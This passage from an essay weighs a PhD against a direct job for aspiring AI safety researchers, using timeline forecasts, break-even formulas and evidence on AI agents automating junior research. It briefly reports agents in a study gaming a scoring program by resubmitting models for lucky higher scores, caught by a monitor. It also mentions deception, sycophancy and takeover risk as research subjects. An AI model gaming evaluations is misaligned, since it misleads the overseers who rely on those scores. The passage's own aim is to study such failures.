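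For example, if a PhD takes five years, AI has a 50% chance of arriving within that time, and the value of research does not fall, then s is one half. A student with f = 0.4 produces 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 during the PhD and needs another 0.8 from the half that remains, so M must be 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. The table repeats this calculation for other medians and rates of growth, with T = 5 and f = 0.4.

| Median arrival | g = 0 | g = 0.1 | g = 0.2 |
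|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.25 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 3 years | 2.3 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

The value of g is about 0.2 if the field grows by 21% a year and doubling its size halves the value of each person's work. If doubling the field reduces that value by only 30%, g is about 0.1. The choice of g can matter as much as timelines. To justify a PhD, someone with a ten-year median who sets g at 0.2 needs a bigger improvement from it than someone with a three-year median who ignores the field's growth.

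The PhD's topic also matters. A student of machine translation may produce no safety research, in which case f is 0. With a five-year median, this raises the break-even multiplier from 1.6 to 2.0 if g is 0, and from 3.7 to 5.4 if g is 0.2. A student who does 80% as much useful research as a junior employee needs a multiplier of only 1.2 if g is 0. The case for a PhD on any AI topic, rather than on safety specifically, is therefore especially sensitive to timelines, because the student may contribute nothing to safety during the PhD.

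T = 5 is also a generous assumption. With T = 7, roughly the full lag for an American PhD, the multiplier for a five-year median rises from 1.6 to 2.0. If g is 0.2, it rises from 3.7 to 6.8.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula's largest omission is learning on the job. In the formula, a direct hire produces one unit a year forever, but real employees improve. Suppose their output doubles after five years. With a five-year median, f = 0.4 and g = 0, the PhD graduate then has to produce 2.6 units a year to make up for the wait, instead of 1.6. That is only 1.3 times what the employee produces by then. People who compare their skills before and after a PhD will overestimate what the PhD added, because they would also have improved on the job.

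The formula also assumes that every student joins a safety organisation. If only half do, the multiplier doubles from 1.6 to 3.2, because those who join have to make up for those who don't.

Other omitted factors favour the PhD. Safety research may still be useful after transformative AI arrives, as Lawsen pointed out. Students can leave early if transformative AI seems closer than they thought. And students advised by a professor outside safety don't use any of the field's scarce supervision.

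No study has measured M for AI safety. The formula only shows how large the improvement would have to be.

### How soon do forecasters expect powerful AI?

People who have closely studied when powerful AI will arrive still disagree by decades. In *Broad timelines* (2026), Ord argues that this disagreement should make everyone less certain. He thinks people should hold broad timelines, giving serious weight both to AI arriving in a few years and to its taking several decades.

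Part of the disagreement is about what to forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when most of its panel would agree that AGI existed. To qualify as AGI, a system had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. AI could change civilisation before it met that standard in every occupation.

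The table compares these forecasts with Ord's and two earlier ones. Ord's essay gives the forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. Trevor Levin's 2026 article for Multiplier gives the one by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
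| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | March 2031 | 25% chance by September 2028 |
| Ord | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the speed of scientific progress | 2038 | 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 | |
| AI experts | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 25% chance by 2039, 75% by 2065 |

The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would come before 2100. To be worth it, a five-year PhD needs a multiplier of only about 1.1 for someone who agrees with the experts, provided the value of research doesn't fall, but at least 1.6 for someone who agrees with Kokotajlo or Greenblatt.

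The track record of recent forecasts is a reason to lean towards the earlier dates. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos had reached 3.1 hours.

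The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also now expects AI to have a greater impact by 2040. On a scale where electricity is an 8 and the rise of humans is a 10, the average rating rose over about nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These averages cover the 264 panelists who answered the question both times.

Some short-term forecasts for 2025 were very accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. But where the median forecast was far from the result, it was too low. The median forecast for Cybench, which tests hacking skills, was 62%, and the actual score was 82%.

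AI progress has been a little slower than the fastest forecasts predicted. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimated in its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed. Its forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a government-imposed slowdown would give PhD students more time than Kokotajlo's median suggests.

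*A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that nearly all the individual forecasters it tracked who revised their timelines during 2025 moved them later, while all who revised them between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. A student who chose between a PhD and a direct hire based on the latest median forecast might want to reverse that decision twice before graduating.

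### Planning for more than one date

Ord lists completing a PhD among the projects that can be very valuable, but only after several years. His own example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI will come sooner, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. By the same reasoning, the chance of finishing too late lowers the expected value of a five-year PhD by only about a fifth.

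But long training has drawbacks besides the risk of finishing too late. Ord agrees that direct work on AI safety is worth more now because fewer people are doing it, and thinks that in some cases this matters more than that risk. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they take timelines into account, which is much less encouraging than 80%.

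Some students may choose a job mainly because they dread being halfway through a PhD when powerful AI arrives. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord considers it a mistake to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the most impact. A decision can be right even if the person making it expects to regret it in some futures.

In his article, Levin considers a similar choice between taking a policy job in January 2027 and first doing a two-year master's. He supposes the degree would make the person 40% more useful each year until 2036. If transformative AI came at the end of 2033, the two options would be equally valuable, because seven years of ordinary work equal five years at 1.4 times the value. When Levin uses a range of dates instead, the degree is slightly better.

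He then asks when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Greenblatt assigned 15% of their importance to the years before 2029, 25% to 2029–32, 20% to 2033–36 and the rest to later years. With these weights, and counting only the years up to 2036, the job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The student misses the years before 2029, so the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63.

Finally, Levin counts work before 2029 three times as heavily as later work, because fewer people are working on the problem and it is clearer which companies and political leaders will matter. The job's score rises to 90, while the degree's stays at 63. A weight of 1.2 would have produced a tie. Levin took the threefold weight from answers to a slightly different question in an internal survey, and he warns that it could be totally wrong.

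A PhD from 2027 to the end of 2032 would miss more of the early period, but its benefits might continue well beyond 2036. If the student did 40% as much useful research as an employee, the multiplier would need to be about 1.4 under Greenblatt's weights. Adding Levin's weights, which also cut the value of work after 2036 to a third, would raise the multiplier to about 2.3.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) questions whether scenarios in which powerful AI arrives early deserve so much extra weight. It defines leverage as how much good a person can do if AI arrives at a particular time, and considers scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If AI arrives later, the safety community has more time to train researchers and learn which strategies work.

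Preventing an AI takeover also does more good if the future that follows is better. One contributor to Forethought's note estimated that a future without a takeover would be worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and another estimated 54% more. By these estimates, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The contributors said they could have reached the opposite result on another day.

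Forethought still thinks that experienced researchers who can do useful work immediately should probably concentrate on short timelines. Few beginners can do that. A PhD student who graduates in 2033 will miss the 2027 scenario but have about two years to work before the end of 2035, and 12 before the end of 2045. The student loses little by missing the 2027 scenario if they couldn't have contributed much by then anyway.

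In 2023, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that newcomers were adopting short timelines and dropping everything to work on urgent projects, although many lacked the skills to make much difference quickly. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, he suggested that they write down how likely they thought AGI was in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and make a plan for each date. They would then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk from AI, multiply that by the probability of the date, and work towards the plan with the highest score.

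Someone doing this exercise at the end of 2026 would need later dates, and should score every plan against every date. Suppose they give AGI a 30% chance of arriving early, 40% midway and 30% late, and score a job and a PhD as follows.

| Plan | Early (30%) | Midway (40%) | Late (30%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety job now | 3 | 6 | 8 | 5.7 |
| PhD first | 0 | 4 | 12 | 5.2 |

Scoring each plan only for the AGI arrival date that suits it gives the PhD 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 and the job at most 0.4 × 6 = 2.4. Adding up the scores for all the dates puts the job ahead, because it is useful whenever AGI arrives.

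Readers disagreed with Kidd about how long beginners need. One thought people tended to overestimate the time, and knew of a few beginners who had made useful contributions within their first year, though they generally had a background in AI. The same reader told beginners to consider the field's growth, since being one of 300 researchers seemed more useful than being one of 1,500.

### Can students change their minds?

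A PhD student doesn't have to commit to all five years at the start. Lawsen noted that it is easier to leave a PhD than to enter one. Suppose that after two years, a student learns that powerful AI will arrive in three more. Finishing the degree would take all three years, but quitting would let the student spend them in a safety job. If the chance of such a warning is 30%, being able to quit adds an average of 0.9 years of safety work.

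Leaving a PhD when powerful AI looks close helps only if the warning comes early enough and an organisation has a job for someone who hasn't finished. If the first clear sign is AGI itself, leaving is pointless. By contrast, people in jobs who learn that AI is further away can still start a PhD. Lawsen thought this was a reason to act as though timelines were short, but wasn't sure which of the two effects was stronger.

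The option is also worth little to a student who would find it very hard to quit, however clear the warning.

One reply to Kidd's proposal pointed out that revisiting a plan often isn't enough if the plan has produced no new evidence. A student in a group with no interest in safety could reach the third year without learning whether a safety organisation would want them. An internship in the second summer would help them find out while there was still time to leave.

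### Should the community decide how many people do PhDs?

Tristan Cook agreed with Lawsen that personal fit was important, but disagreed that timelines made little difference. Cook thought the safety community should ideally estimate how many of its members ought to do PhDs. Since most people's timelines had shortened, that number had probably fallen, so individuals would need to be a better fit than before to justify a PhD. Cook also suspected that Lawsen's advice would push more people towards PhDs.

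Lawsen replied that centrally deciding what fraction of people should do each thing is usually a poor way to allocate talent, but admitted giving no argument for this. An obvious argument is that a planner doesn't know what the applicant knows about a supervisor, a job offer or their own mental health.

Cook's view doesn't require anyone to assign people to routes. If 100 beginners have multipliers from a PhD spread evenly between 1 and 3, and each does a PhD only when their multiplier exceeds the break-even multiplier, then fit determines who does one. The number who do still depends heavily on timelines. Ignoring the field's growth, about 88 will do a PhD if the median time to powerful AI is ten years, 70 if it is five and 35 if it is three.

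Individuals deciding separately can still produce a poor mix of plans across the community, because the value of each choice depends on what others do. If everyone shares the same forecast and follows Kidd's method, too many people may choose the same plan. As a correction, Todd suggested in his reply to Lawsen that if short, medium and long timelines were equally likely, the community might put 70% of its effort into short timelines and 15% into each of the others. Ord likewise wants funders and career advisers to consider the whole portfolio, but he worries that people already working on AI risk neglect projects that take five years or more.

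Todd's percentages could help funders decide how many fellowships and PhD scholarships to pay for, even though they don't show what any particular person should do. But to know whether the field should move towards or away from PhDs, funders would also need to know how many future safety researchers are already doing them. Nobody seems to have counted, and Levin, whose own weights favour early work, wasn't sure the field's current balance was far wrong.

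## Does the choice change when AI does junior research work?

Beginners on both routes have traditionally learned by running other people's experiments. AI agents now do much of this work, since they can write code, run it and respond to the results for hours at a time. Supervisors who can use agents therefore have less reason to give experiments to beginners.

Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate is rough because it uses ratings from Anthropic's own models. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps by as much as three.

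Agents can also do some of the exercises that beginners use to prove themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a paper's results using the original code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the test. Google DeepMind's old hiring test, reproducing a typical paper in a few hundred hours, was presumably harder because the candidate had to write the code. But an employer can now learn much less about a candidate from a reproduced paper, because an agent may have done most of the work.

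### What employers expect from juniors

Employers interviewed by MATS in late 2025 expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years, and more people with research taste, strategic judgement and the ability to direct AI systems. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they were moving towards agents that build whole features.

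They also found that senior engineers gained more from AI tools than juniors did. Seniors noticed when an agent's code was badly designed and told it what to fix, while juniors often accepted code that someone later had to rewrite. The same can happen with experiments. Suppose an agent writes a test of whether a model can do a dangerous task, and the test counts every refusal as a failure. An experienced researcher would read some of the model's answers and notice the mistake, but a beginner might report that the model can't do the task.

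John Teichman, who conducted the interviews, said in a comment that AI companies still wanted iterators, who run many experiments quickly, but admitted that AI would largely replace those skills within a few years. The companies were therefore looking for iterators with exceptional research taste, or people who could also start new lines of research. When a reader asked whether anyone had checked the predictions from the 2024 interviews, Teichman said MATS hadn't done so formally, but he thought they had been roughly right. The late-2025 forecasts came before most of the rise in Anthropic's estimate, so their estimate of two to five years may be too slow.

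The drop in junior tasks hasn't yet reduced the number of fellowships, since MATS and Anthropic have both expanded theirs. But programmes now look for judgement before they train anyone. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, about 394 of roughly 600 late-stage applicants for experimental research one summer took a test in which they evaluated a hypothetical research direction. MATS had a separate label for applicants it caught misusing AI tools.

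Automation could make supervision even scarcer. In the Center for AI Safety's model, a very able beginner who takes five hours of a senior researcher's week makes up for the lost research only if their role factor is at least 0.23, meaning that the job makes their work worth 23% of a scientist's. If AI agents doubled the senior researcher's output but raised the beginner's by only 50%, the beginner would need a role factor of 0.31. An organisation might therefore become more reluctant to hire beginners even though each of them gets more done.

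Agents could also reduce the supervision beginners need, for example by explaining error messages or checking code. If they cut supervision from five hours a week to three, the required role factor would fall to 0.19, lower than without AI. Employers told MATS that automation was raising the standard for juniors, which suggests that the first effect was stronger in late 2025.

### Agents that fix measurable failures

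*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could do a common kind of safety research. It covered ten ways in which models misbehave, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to find a training method that would make a small open model behave better.

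The agents first surveyed existing research. Each then proposed a method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They continued until they stopped improving, for up to 48 hours. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the scoring program disqualified any method that made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

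The score on each benchmark measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

If training raised a model's honesty from 40% of cases to 70%, the method closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed across three to five benchmarks. This mean is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so the agents couldn't score well by improving on only one.

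The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

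The comparison was unfair to the researchers because they couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' winning method was the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its advantage may have been luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods for people to refine. Another test is more worrying for people who hope to contribute ideas, because 30 runs that started from a human idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

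People still decided which failures to study, checked that the benchmarks measured them, and wrote the rules against cheating. Chen did this work as an Anthropic fellow, so the study is an example of what junior research can become when agents run the experiments. The rules mattered because a monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually an agent resubmitting the same model to try for a higher score by chance.

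The method works only on failures that someone already knows how to measure. When a dangerous behaviour is new, there may be no benchmark for agents to improve on, so someone has to notice the behaviour and design a test for it. That takes the kind of judgement that research leads need. Agents could still work on failures that appear only after days of work, but progress may be slower because each experiment would take much longer.

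### Can AI tell which research is worth doing?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this judgement directly. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write safety research proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers independently scored each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident.

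Almost all the models did about as well as chance at choosing the proposal the experts preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimated that other experienced researchers would choose it 77% of the time. Even Fable's 60% is weak evidence of skill, because coin flips would match the experts on at least 55 of the 92 pairs about 4% of the time, and testing several models makes it more likely that at least one would score that high by luck.

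Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Progress on those tests therefore doesn't seem to have improved the judgement that TASTE measures. TASTE has only 92 pairs, though, so it could miss a modest improvement.

The researchers' lead over the models also depends on the test's conditions. One reader of *TASTE* pointed out that people discussed their choices while the models didn't. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. One of the test's researchers accepted that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of people who have talked. Another reader calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, which may be too little to form a considered opinion. *TASTE* is therefore also evidence that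 experienced researchers often can't judge a proposal well by themselves, which is a problem for anyone who plans to spend years learning to do it.

In other tests, AI did better when someone else had already chosen the problem. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI systems with human experts at designing experiments for a fixed problem, and the best model outperformed the experts. The systems' measured ability had been doubling about every three months. In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

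*IdeaTaste* (2026) points the other way. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers people published in 2026. The proposals matched the topics researchers went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches. Matching later papers is an imperfect measure, since a good idea may be one nobody else had. But experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated the AI proposals less likely to succeed, and gave the lowest ratings to those unlike any human paper.

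Perhaps models design experiments well when a fixed problem makes success easy to define, but badly when they also have to work out what counts as success. Much safety research requires working that out. For example, nobody can directly check whether a method will control a system that doesn't exist yet.

Models are improving at the smaller decisions within a project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tried on real tasks at Epoch AI met the organisation's standard for its staff.

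### Do beginners learn more or less with AI tools?

Agents could help beginners develop research taste much faster. Gleave argued for having a mentor on the assumption that testing an idea takes about six months, but the agents in Chen's study tested an idea in hours. A beginner who predicted the result of each experiment before an agent ran it could check hundreds of predictions in a year, with or without a PhD supervisor. This would cost about $4 an hour plus a GPU, which many students could afford.

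This works best for questions that a short experiment can answer. A beginner who learns only from such questions may become good at raising benchmark scores but remain poor at noticing when a benchmark measures the wrong thing. They still need someone experienced to question their choices so that they learn to notice this.

Beginners may also learn less if they never do the work themselves. Someone who has spent a week finding out why an experiment gave a false result will probably look for the same mistake next time. If an agent fixes the mistake without mentioning it, the beginner may never know it was there. The employers' complaint about juniors who accept bad code fits this worry, but it shows only that juniors lack judgement, as they did before AI tools.

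Records of how people use the tools can't settle the question either. Anthropic studied about 400,000 coding sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of a typical task rose by about 25%, but people can complete more valuable tasks without understanding them any better. A more useful study would give beginners similar projects, let only half of the beginners use agents, and later ask everyone to find hidden flaws in a new experiment without help.

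### Train for judgement, or contribute now?

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. One is that a beginner should do a PhD, because AI is taking over execution and leaving judgement as the scarce skill. This argument assumes that a PhD teaches judgement better than a job does, and that human judgement will still be scarce when the student finishes, around 2033. The employers' forecast offers some support but covers only two to five years.

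Automation also makes the early years of a job less valuable, so a student gives up less by missing them. In the earlier example of a five-year PhD with a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives before it ends, training had to make the graduate 1.6 times as productive to be worth the wait. If agents halve the value of what the student and the direct hire do in those five years, the break-even multiplier falls to 1.3.

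The opposite argument is that beginners should contribute now, because AI may learn to judge research before they graduate. Suppose someone still expects transformative AI in about five years but thinks human research judgement will probably lose its value in three. The multiplier then rises from 1.6 to 2.3, because their useful career would probably be shorter. Rapid progress on *TasteVal* supports this view, but near-chance scores on TASTE count against it.

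The argument for contributing now also depends on beginners having something to contribute. If agents can already run the experiments, a newcomer without judgement may have little to offer, and employers may not hire them. So the argument applies mostly to people who already have some research experience or can build the tests and monitoring that agents need.

Human judgement could remain valuable even if AI judgement becomes better on average, because someone has to decide whether to trust the AI. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers can be dangerous on tasks that are hard to supervise, because people may miss the AI's mistakes. An AI system that recommended a flawed safety method would be a poor judge of that method. A person checking it would need to understand the research well enough to disagree, and people get little practice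 at that in a PhD spent doing the work set out in a professor's grant or in a job spent approving agents' code.
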